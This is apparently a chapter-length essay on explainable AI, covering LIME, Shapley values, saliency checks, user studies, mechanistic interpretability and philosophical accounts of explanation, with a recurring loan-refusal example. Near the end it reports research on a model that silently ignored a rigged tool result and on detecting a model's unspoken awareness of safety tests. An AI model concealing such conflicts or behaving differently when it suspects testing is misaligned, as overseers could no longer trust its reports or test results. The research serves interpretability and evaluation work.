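The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might be wrong. Perhaps pregnant women also received more aggressive care, and the networks rated them as low-risk too. They used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but anyone could find the weight for asthma and change it.

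Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to 14,199 of the old patient records. They used about 70 per cent of them to train a model that adds up a separate risk curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features, and tested it on the rest. It scored 0.857, slightly better than two more complex methods and logistic regression, which scored 0.843. It had also learned the asthma pattern, and it gave lower risk scores to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, possibly for the same reason. A doctor could see and redraw each curve, but the asthma curve did not show the reason for the pattern. People had to supply that from their knowledge of hospitals, much as a student had to learn from outside MYCIN why tetracycline is bad for young children.

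Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that models like this should replace black boxes wherever the stakes are high. She says separate explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation exactly matched the model's calculations, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

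An explanation can also predict a model's outputs correctly while using factors the model doesn't use. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica built a simpler model that approximated COMPAS and included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a simpler model that approximates COMPAS might use race even if COMPAS used only age and criminal history.

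An explanation can be accurate without being a copy of the model, so the argument that explanations must be wrong goes too far. For example, the statement "you would have qualified with $1,000 less debt" can be exactly true of a network with millions of weights. Rudin finds such counterfactual explanations insufficient, partly because the smallest change that would reverse a decision may differ from person to person, but this is an objection to their usefulness rather than their accuracy.

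Rudin's practical argument is stronger, at least for lending. She calls it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate, particularly when the data consist of meaningful columns such as age or income. One of her example models predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from one Florida county, these three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists.

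Thomson, van Stein and colleagues take the opposite view in *The Opaque Nature of Intelligence and the Pursuit of Explainable AI*, that more interpretable models are generally less accurate. The pneumonia results give some support to each side, since the networks easily beat logistic regression on one set of patients, while a better readable model did very well on another. Rudin accepts that deep networks brought large gains in image recognition. A bank working from a table of incomes and debts probably has a readable alternative, but it is much less clear that there is one for a bank that wants a model to read applications in plain English.

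### LIME

Suppose the bank keeps its network and wants to tell the applicant how much each factor contributed to her refusal. Researchers call this feature attribution. For simplicity, suppose only high debts and late payments matter, and she has both. The network gives a refusal probability of 0.10 to an application with neither factor, 0.40 with high debts alone, 0.20 with late payments alone, and 0.80 with both.

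One popular method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. LIME fits a simple model that imitates the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single case. It chooses the simple model with this formula:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the woman's application and f is the bank's network. G is a family of simple models, such as all those that add up points, and g is one member of it. πₓ gives more weight to altered versions of the application that more closely resemble hers. L measures how badly g reproduces the network's outputs for these versions, given those weights. Ω(g) is a penalty for g's complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero up to a certain number of words and to infinity beyond that. "Argmin" selects the g that makes the sum of L and Ω(g) smallest, and this g is the explanation,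 ξ(x).

To find g, the program removes randomly chosen factors from the application, runs each altered version through the network, and records the output. For each version, it squares the difference between the network's output and g's output, then multiplies the square by the version's weight. It looks for the g that minimizes the sum of these products.

With two factors, there are four versions to try. Suppose the woman's own application has a weight of 1, and a version's weight halves for each factor removed. The best-fitting simple model then starts at −0.03 and adds 0.50 for high debts and 0.30 for late payments.

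| Factors present | Network's refusal probability | Weight | LIME's approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.80 | 1 | 0.77 |
| High debts only | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Late payments only | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.03 |

The approximation is best for her own application and worst for the version least like it, where it gives an impossible negative probability. This is expected, because the method is meant to be accurate only near one case. A more awkward problem is that someone has to decide how quickly the weights fall. If all four versions counted equally, the figures would be 0.45 for debts and 0.25 for late payments, so her explanation would change even though the network and her application stayed the same.

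LIME can still reveal serious faults that an accuracy score does not show. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that sorted messages from internet discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94 per cent accuracy on messages it had not trained on. For one message, the words that affected the program's classification included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group.

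Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a simple model may not fit at all if the network behaves erratically even among similar cases. Thomson and colleagues add that the random changes can give different scores for the same factor and may create impossible cases, such as a loan applicant who has mortgage payments but no mortgage.

### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed a method called SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses Shapley values, which in game theory divide a group's joint earnings among its members. In the loan case, the earnings correspond to the rise in refusal probability from 0.10 to 0.80.

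The calculation adds the factors one at a time. If high debts come first, they raise the probability by 0.30, from 0.10 to 0.40, and late payments then raise it by 0.40, to 0.80. If late payments come first, they add only 0.10, and high debts then add 0.60. Nothing about the application makes either order the right one, so the method averages over both. Debts get (0.30 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.45, and late payments get (0.40 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.25. The shares add up to the whole rise of 0.70.

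For any number of factors M, the share of factor i is:

φᵢ = sum over S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

S stands for each set of the other factors in turn, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of factors in it. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. In the loan case, this fraction is always one half. The second bracket is the change in the output when i is added to S. Ten factors have 3,628,800 possible orders, so software usually approximates the result.

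Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only way to divide an output into added shares that has three properties:

- The starting value and the shares add up exactly to the model's output. Here they make 0.80, whereas the LIME approximation in the table reached only 0.77.
- A factor that is missing from the case gets a share of zero.
- If a model changes so that a factor adds at least as much as before in every combination, its share does not fall.

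This is a good reason to prefer Shapley values to other added shares, but it doesn't show that added shares describe the network well. In practice, most models can't run with an input missing, so SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and fills the gaps with values from other cases. A common shortcut treats the features as independent, which may pair a very low income with a mortgage that no bank would have granted.

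The shares do not show that the factors interact. High debts add 0.30 for someone who pays on time and 0.60 for someone who doesn't, so the share of 0.45 is not the effect for either of them. A second network might give 0.55 for high debts alone and 0.35 for late payments alone, but otherwise agree with the first. Its factors don't interact, yet the shares are again 0.45 and 0.25. Suppose two banks each use one of these networks and refuse anyone whose probability is above 0.50. If the woman's late payments disappeared from her record, the first bank would approve her at 0.40 and the second would refuse her at 0.55, although both would have sent her the same explanation. Thomson and colleagues note that interaction can be measured separately, but that the measures can take too much computing to be practical.

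The shares also don't show why debt should count. Debt could get a share of 0.45 whether the network had learned something true about household budgets or picked up an accident of the bank's records, like the asthma pattern. The loan officer could at least have told her why lenders worry about debts.

### Saliency maps and random weights

When the input is a picture, feature attribution often produces a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the picture that supposedly mattered. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back, and compared the maps before and after. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change a great deal.

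The simplest kind of map records how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter the output. These maps changed substantially when the network's weights were randomized, as did those from a method called GradCAM. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM barely changed, even when all the weights were random. They looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using the network.

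In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, which forced the networks to memorise arbitrary answers. The Guided Backpropagation map for a handwritten zero still highlighted most of the digit. Someone who saw only this map could easily have taken it for a sensible explanation. The result supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that people can't judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it.

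These results don't settle which methods are good. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the random-weights test depends on the pictures and the task. Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the test on pictures made to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. Researchers still use the original procedure, for instance in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). A method that passes has met only a minimum requirement, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong things. Even an accurate map doesn't show what the network does with the highlighted area. Rudin gives the example of a picture of a husky for which the maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" were almost the same. To learn how the network uses the highlighted area, researchers have to examine its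 internal states.

### Do explanations help the people who get them?

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a system interpretable if someone can explain or present it in terms that people understand. Under this definition, researchers can't show that a method works by mathematics alone. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three levels of evaluation. In application-grounded evaluation, researchers give explanations to the people who will use them in their real work, such as loan officers, and measure whether they catch more errors. In human-grounded evaluation, ordinary people do a simpler task, such as predicting the model's output or saying what would have to change to reverse it. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of rules in a model. It costs little, and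 they consider it most appropriate once earlier experiments have shown that the stand-in corresponds to what people understand. They also allow it for methods at an early stage, or where experiments on people would be unethical.

The Shapley values for the loan might well fail a human-grounded test. A reader who subtracted 0.25 from 0.80 would expect the applicant to be refused even without the late payments, but the first network would have approved her in that case.

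Most researchers seem not to test their explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and counted 128, or 0.7 per cent, that had done so. The true figure is probably higher, because they checked only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation", and their search terms did not include "user study". But they point out that even if their count were ten times too low, the figure would be only 7 per cent. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had involved users.

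The existing experiments are not very encouraging. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles on tasks in which people choose between fixed options. People did better with a model's advice and an explanation than with no help, but only slightly better than with the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the real benefit may be smaller still. The type of explanation (feature attribution, counterfactual or example) made no significant difference. For loans in particular, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), which used a loan-repayment task, describes the earlier evidence on feature-based explanations as insufficient.

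An average like this can hide differences between tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments in which people judged pieces of text with a model's help. Explanations reliably improved their accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews, but did little when they judged whether a text was positive or negative. In the second task, showing the important words in colour gave people hardly any useful information that they weren't already using.

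In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) trained a readable model on too little data so that it would make mistakes people could see, such as predicting more bicycle rentals in high winds. Then 42 participants studied the model's curves, practised with feedback, and made their own predictions. Their predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model. They answered 48 per cent of questions about the model's behaviour correctly, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Participants who could ask a chatbot about the model did no better than those with a fixed page of answers.

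Everyone in the experiment saw the curves, so the results can't show how much of the improvement came from the curves and how much from practice or common sense. Most people know that fewer people cycle in a gale. A refused borrower who reads that her debts contributed 0.45 has no comparable knowledge of how often people like her default, and may not be able to tell if the model is wrong.

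## Does looking inside a model explain its answers?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the parts of a trained network with identifiable functions and trace how they combine to produce an output. LIME and SHAP change a network's inputs and compare the outputs. Mechanistic interpretability researchers also change the activations inside the network. They have an advantage over physiologists studying brains because they can read every activation exactly, set it to any value, and run the same input again.

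### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic language model, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin". A person would probably get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training text.

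Many of the model's neurons (its nodes) respond to several things that seem unrelated, so the researchers studied a second network instead. They trained this network, called the replacement model, to imitate the neurons using 30 million features. A feature is a unit that stays inactive on most text and often responds to one recognisable concept. Researchers label each feature by reading passages that activate it.

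They ran the Dallas sentence through the replacement model and drew an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features influenced other features and the answer. They removed the features that made little difference and grouped similar ones by hand. In the simplified graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates features that make the model more likely to name a capital city, and these combine with the Texas features to favour "Austin". A shorter path also leads to "Austin" without passing through the Texas features.

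The graph is only a hypothesis. The word "Dallas" might activate the Texas features in any sentence, even when nothing later in the network uses them. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tested the hypothesis by intervening in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

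Next, the researchers gave the model the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and recorded which California features became active. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas sentence and activated the California ones, the model output "Sacramento".

This is good evidence that the model's internal representation of Texas helped cause the original answer. If it had been a by-product, the answer would have stayed "Austin" when the researchers replaced it. Crude damage to a network can also change its answer, but is unlikely to produce the capital of the state the researchers had put in. The researchers also settled their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

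### What the substitute may hide

The graph shows how the replacement model works, and the original may work differently. The replacement model reproduces the original's activations imperfectly, so the researchers make up the difference with correction terms that nobody can interpret. The replacement model also copies the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves from one word to another, so the graph does not explain why information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence.

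Šekrst and Geld compare the replacement to the model organisms that biologists study, hoping the results will apply to other species. Two networks can produce the same outputs in different ways, so comparing outputs can't show whether the replacement works like the original. The Sacramento result is some evidence that it does, because the result came from the original network, and a badly mistaken graph would tend to predict effects that never appear. But the features that the researchers suppressed and activated belonged to the replacement, so Šekrst and Geld think the result reduces the problem without solving it.

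The method also guarantees some of the agreement between graph and experiment. Lindsey and colleagues hold the altered activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so features before that layer must respond as the graph predicts. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers.

Researchers built substitutes because of superposition, the suspected overlap of a network's features. The best-known tool for separating overlapping features is the sparse autoencoder. It rewrites an activation as a combination of directions from a learned dictionary, then rebuilds the activation from that combination. The dictionary has more directions than the activation has numbers. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt activation and penalises using many directions at once.

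Suppose an activation is (1.4, 1.4) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). The autoencoder could rebuild the activation from 1.4 times (1, 0) plus 1.4 times (0, 1), or from 2 times (0.7, 0.7) alone. The penalty is lower for the second option. Researchers might find that the (0.7, 0.7) direction is active whenever a text mentions overdue payments.

The training does not reward readability, however, so someone has to label each direction afterwards and check how well the label predicts the direction's activity on other text. Šekrst and Geld note that a label can pass this check even if it names something that only tends to occur alongside what the direction tracks.

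### Are single neurons readable after all?

Researchers would not need a substitute if they could read the neurons themselves. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the Dallas study using the original neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, a model whose weights anyone can download. They found small sets of neurons for particular steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by altering them.

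They also tested their method on grammar. After "The parents", a model should prefer "are" to "is". Arora and colleagues kept a chosen set of neurons working, set all the others to their average values, and measured how much of this preference survived:

faithfulness = (preference with only the chosen neurons − preference with none) / (preference in the intact model − preference with none)

If the intact model preferred "are" by 4 points, the chosen neurons alone gave a preference of 3, and averaging every neuron gave 0, the score would be 0.75. About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect score. Switching off those same neurons removed almost all the preference, so the set was missing few important ones. The researchers used an approximation of the model to choose the neurons but ran these tests on the model itself.

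Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main job and another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs. (A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign counts as a pole.) In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

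Cammarata blames some of the earlier pessimism on poor tools. One neuron responded to the Titanic and also, it seemed, to unrelated text. In many of these passages, it was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it examined only the preceding words. Other neurons seem to mix concepts because they came to detect more things during training. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

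The 90 per cent figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the number changes with the thresholds. The "iy" neuron makes sense to someone who watched it develop, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might reasonably say it did two things.

Two later studies support a more careful version of the claim. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. A second model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text, a fairly easy comparison. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons mix unrelated concepts.

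In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One Llama neuron is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about who wrote a Gospel. Its output shows the connection, because it adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of the neurons involved represent something related to the fact.

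Researchers in 2023 were probably too pessimistic about neurons, then, but an explanation made of readable neurons may still be far too long to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each piece of text to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest does, 21.5 per cent against 37.9 per cent, but it has so many more that it needs about twenty times the number. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that it is also unclear how far these findings extend to the leading companies' own models, because their designs are not public.

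### Turning activations into English

Someone still has to interpret a list of neurons or features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write the description instead. They used two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation in the place where a word would normally go and writes a few short passages about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only these passages and has to reproduce the original activation. Anthropic said when it announced the method that the second copy is needed because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can check the description directly.

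The difference between the original and the rebuilt activation trains both copies. The reconstructor's weights shift so that its next attempt is closer. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

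If guessing the mean gave an error of 0.50 and the autoencoder's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 0.70. A perfect copy scores 1. The trained autoencoders for three Claude models reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, or even to be about the activation in any ordinary sense. Training with plain copies of the model was unstable, and the verbalizer wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, which had to imagine what a language model would be processing at the end of each text. This brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and a penalty kept later descriptions close to that style. The score fell only slightly when the researchers paraphrased the finished descriptions or translated them into French, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carried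 most of the information.

One of their experiments used a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally continues it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had started the second line, the verbalizer's description mentioned a rabbit. Lindsey and colleagues had found similar signs of planning in the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing features.

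To test whether this state affected the rhyme, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one rebuilt activation from the other, and added a scaled-up copy of the difference to the model's activation at the line break. About half the time, the model then produced lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Some of the other lines were garbled. The researchers suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, or may be spread over several words.

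The descriptions have also led to unexpected discoveries. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. The descriptions kept referring to Russian well before the reply began, as if that were the user's first language. This made the researchers suspect that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language, and they found that this had happened.

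### Identifying a state and saying what it does

Šekrst and Geld object that a description can be good enough to rebuild an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. In their example, a description claims that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The listed words may already be enough for the reconstructor to produce the activation. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news would not affect the score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording moved the rebuilt activation.

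The same could happen with a loan application. A verbalizer might describe an activation as "debt payments at 43 per cent of income; the model is rejecting the applicant because of her debts". The mention of debt payments alone might be enough to rebuild the activation. The description would then score just as well if the model were rejecting her because of a sentence about her religion.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time to test which ones affect the reconstructor's score. Deleting true claims about the text hurt the score more than deleting false ones, but deleting a false claim related to the text hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. They see this as a weak sign that the reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones. Šekrst and Geld think it responds to how close a claim is to the text's subject, and that true claims help more because they are usually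 the closest. They add that if training penalized false claims, those claims should have become rarer as it went on, but their rate stayed roughly flat.

In the original paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the verbalizer often invents details and could in principle infer things that the activation doesn't contain. They say their accuracy tests cover only claims about the text, not claims about the model's processing. They advise people to look for themes that recur over several words and treat them as hypotheses to check in some other way. In one case, they asked Opus 4.6 to use a tool for a sum whose answer is 491, after rigging the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that, and an attribution graph supported this account.

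The reply works wherever such a check exists, but Šekrst and Geld worry mainly about uses where none does, such as finding out whether a model takes a conversation to be a safety test when its output doesn't mention one. In the experiments, references to testing appeared in the descriptions more often during real tests than in ordinary use, and tended to appear less often when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the method can detect unspoken awareness of testing, though they accept that nobody can observe the belief itself. Šekrst and Geld answer that the same pattern would appear if the model's internal state merely registered that prompts looked artificial. They seem to be right, although someone who only wants to know which test results to distrust might not need to settle whether the state is a belief.

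### Could the loan applicant use a mechanism?

Suppose the bank uses a language model, and its engineers trace why the model refused the woman's application as successfully as Lindsey and colleagues traced "Austin". Their graph runs from her debt payments to features for a household that can't keep up with its payments, and from there to "reject". When they suppress those features, the model approves her. This would be a correct causal explanation of the refusal, but the woman can't suppress the model's features herself. To tell her how much debt she would have to pay off to be approved, the bank only needs to run her application again with different figures.

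Knowing the mechanism could help her indirectly. Rerunning an application tests only the changes someone thinks to make, whereas a graph or a description might reveal a factor nobody had thought of, as happened with the Russian replies. If features for the applicant's religion turned out to be active, the bank could delete the sentence that mentions it and see whether the application was still refused. That would show whether the bank's letter about her debts had left something out, which matters because American rules require the stated reasons to be accurate. But this would take skilled work on each application and might not produce a result. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

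## Do philosophers' accounts of explanation fit what these methods produce?

Researchers call both a list of Shapley values and a graph of a network's features explanations, though the two have little in common. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about what counts as an explanation. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) reports that the early positivists thought science should only describe the world, and that "why" questions were impossible to answer or worthless. The modern debate began in 1948, when Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out exact conditions for a scientific explanation.

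### Laws, interventions and mechanisms

Hempel and Oppenheim held that explaining an event means deducing it from true premises, including at least one general law that the deduction requires. For example, we can deduce that a steel ball will move across a table from the law that magnetic fields attract ferrous metals and the fact that someone has brought a magnet close. The bank's refusal of the loan applicant would follow in the same way from the scorecard's rule against lending to anyone whose debt payments exceed 40 per cent of income and the fact that hers take 43 per cent. Hempel later allowed statistical laws, which make the event highly probable instead of certain.

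A deduction can meet these conditions and still explain nothing. If the scorecard refuses only people whose debts are over 40 per cent, anyone can deduce from the woman's refusal that her debts are high, but the refusal doesn't explain her debts. Or suppose a magician puts a spell on some salt and then drops it in water. All salt under a spell dissolves in water, so one can deduce that this salt dissolved, but the spell doesn't explain why, because salt dissolves without one.

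James Woodward's account deals with both cases because it requires an explanation to show how the outcome would differ if something changed. Removing the spell would not stop the salt dissolving, and withdrawing the refusal would not reduce the woman's debts, so neither counts as an explanation. According to *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023), an explanation on this account needs a generalisation that links the values of one variable to the values of another, along with the actual value of the first. The generalisation must be at least roughly true, give the right result for the actual case, and correctly give a different result for some other value of the first variable that an intervention could bring about.

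In the earlier example of a network that refuses anyone with a refusal probability above 0.50, the woman had high debts and late payments and scored 0.80. With the same debts but no late payments, she would have scored 0.40. On Woodward's account, the generalisation relating late payments to the score, together with the fact that she paid late, explains why she was refused.

For Woodward, an intervention on a factor must override whatever normally sets its value, affect the result only through that factor, and be independent of the result's other causes. Suppose the woman sells her car to pay off a debt, and the network also uses car ownership. If her next application gets a different answer, she can't tell whether the debt or the car made the difference. The bank can find out by changing only the debt figure and running the application again, so Woodward's account is unusually easy to apply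 to a network. Buijsman objects that most counterfactual tools show people a single altered case and leave out the generalisation.

A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of a system and shows how their organised activities produce the result. For the loan network, the parts might be its nodes, which pass weighted sums from the application to the output. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires such an explanation to give a causal chain with no unexplained gaps. The graph that Lindsey and colleagues drew for the Dallas sentence does not meet this requirement because it contains correction terms that nobody can interpret.

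Some philosophers of mechanism think an explanation should include only the details that make a difference between the actual result and a specified alternative, such as between refusal and approval. Buijsman points out that every weight in a network might make some difference. The suggested remedy is to describe the mechanism more coarsely, for example by its training data and number of layers. This might help a bank improve its model, but it seems too coarse to explain why the bank refused one woman. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) say in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that neuroscientists have a similar problem, and they propose principles for getting from observations of a complex network to claims about its mechanism.

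Pragmatic accounts of explanation, such as Bas van Fraassen's, start from what the person asking wants to know. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam ate it rather than someone else, or why he ate the apple rather than the pie. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, uses this example to show that when a bank refuses an applicant, her "why?" can also mean several things. She may want to know what would have got her approved, or why the bank uses this model at all.

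The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen makes too much depend on context. If context also determines which facts are relevant, an applicant who believes in astrology could accept her star sign as the explanation of the model's decision. Räz avoids this by using context to determine what she is asking and requiring the answer to depend on facts about the model. If she wants to know which similar applications would have passed, the answer has to depend on the model's decision boundary.

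### Is a list of weights an explanation?

Erasmus and colleagues, who count a complete list of a network's weights as an explanation, argue that networks meet the conditions of several existing accounts of explanation. In their view, something explains an event because of how it relates to the event, such as by deduction or causation, and extra detail doesn't break that relation. Suppose a law about magnets explains why a ball moved. If a physicist replaces that law with several deeper laws that jointly imply it, the ball's movement still follows. Similarly, adding a million parts to a mechanism doesn't stop it from being a mechanism.

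Erasmus and colleagues apply philosophers' accounts of explanation to an 18-layer network that grades the density of breast tissue in X-rays. One can deduce each grade from the weights, the image and the rule that the output is the most probable category, or describe the same process as a mechanism of nodes and signals. Details of the training, which used 41,479 images, can explain statistically why the grades are usually accurate. A doctor may understand none of these explanations. Erasmus and colleagues think the doctor then needs an interpretation, which turns an explanation into one that is easier to understand.

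Some interpretations are local, meaning they cover only some of the original cases. If a network has learned to output |x|, the size of a number without its sign, the simpler rule f(x) = x is exactly right for someone who cares only about positive numbers. Interpretations can also be approximate, and LIME's scores are both local and approximate.

Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, replies that the claim that opaque networks are explainable is "either trivial or false". It is trivial if an explanation is just whatever produced the output, known or unknown, and false if an explanation has to be a true description that somebody can give. Hempel said that laws are not "conveniently telescoped summaries of finite sets of data", and Páez thinks a list of weights is only a collection of particular facts about one custom-made device, rather than a law. Páez also argues that a network's calculations can't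 be explained as a mechanism, because they are mathematical operations and talk of causes in them is an analogy. The computer's circuits do have causes and effects, but Páez sees no way to match them to the calculations.

The point about laws is the strongest of these. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), though optimistic about such a theory, describes mechanistic interpretability as largely qualitative, with few simple governing laws. But elsewhere in the chapter, Páez calls models "akin to a law of nature" because they cover infinitely many possible inputs. Unlike a summary of past decisions, the bank's network determines what would happen to applications that nobody has submitted.

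Páez's other arguments are less convincing. One is that nobody can verify which weights produced an output, because many different sets of weights would fit the training data about equally well. That shows the data don't single out one network, but a bank that has trained a network can read the weights it is using. His objection to causes depends on a physical idea of causation. Engineers can turn a refusal into an approval by changing one activation, which is enough to make that activation a cause on Woodward's account. Páez wonders why Erasmus and colleagues did not use that account. They avoided it because Woodward wants explanations to be deeper or more satisfying, and they think an explanation can exist without being either.

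Páez would rather drop the word "explanation" and aim for understanding, which researchers can test by what people can do. In one experiment that Páez cites, people who saw only counterfactuals about a system's advice were no better than people with no explanation at identifying the decisive factor or predicting new advice. People who saw rules were better at identifying the factor but not at predicting new advice.

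Räz disagrees with Erasmus and colleagues for a different reason. In Räz's view, the whole history of an output is not an explanation because it is too large for anyone to grasp. An explanation has to be both graspable and grounded in facts, and these requirements conflict because making something graspable usually means leaving out or distorting some facts. Since philosophers have no agreed theory of explanation, showing that a network fits one account doesn't show that the result is any good. Räz hopes instead for a limited set of reasonable questions about models, each with its own acceptable answers. This would probably help the loan applicant more than settling what counts as an "explanation".

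### Simplified models of a model

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) argues that most post-hoc methods produce something closer to a scientific model than to an explanation. Newtonian physics, for example, is good enough for much everyday engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales, and physicists know roughly where this happens. A simple model fitted around one loan application may also be reliable for similar applications and misleading about the network as a whole, but the applicant usually doesn't know where it stops working.

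Even for cases close to the one being explained, a single importance score for each factor can mislead. Someone who believes an insect is a bee because it has six legs and four wings won't change her mind on hearing that it has three wings, since it has probably lost one. If it has two, she may decide it is a fly. The importance of wings therefore depends on how many are missing. Another difficulty is that a method testing the effect of salary has to substitute a different salary, and it is unclear which one to choose.

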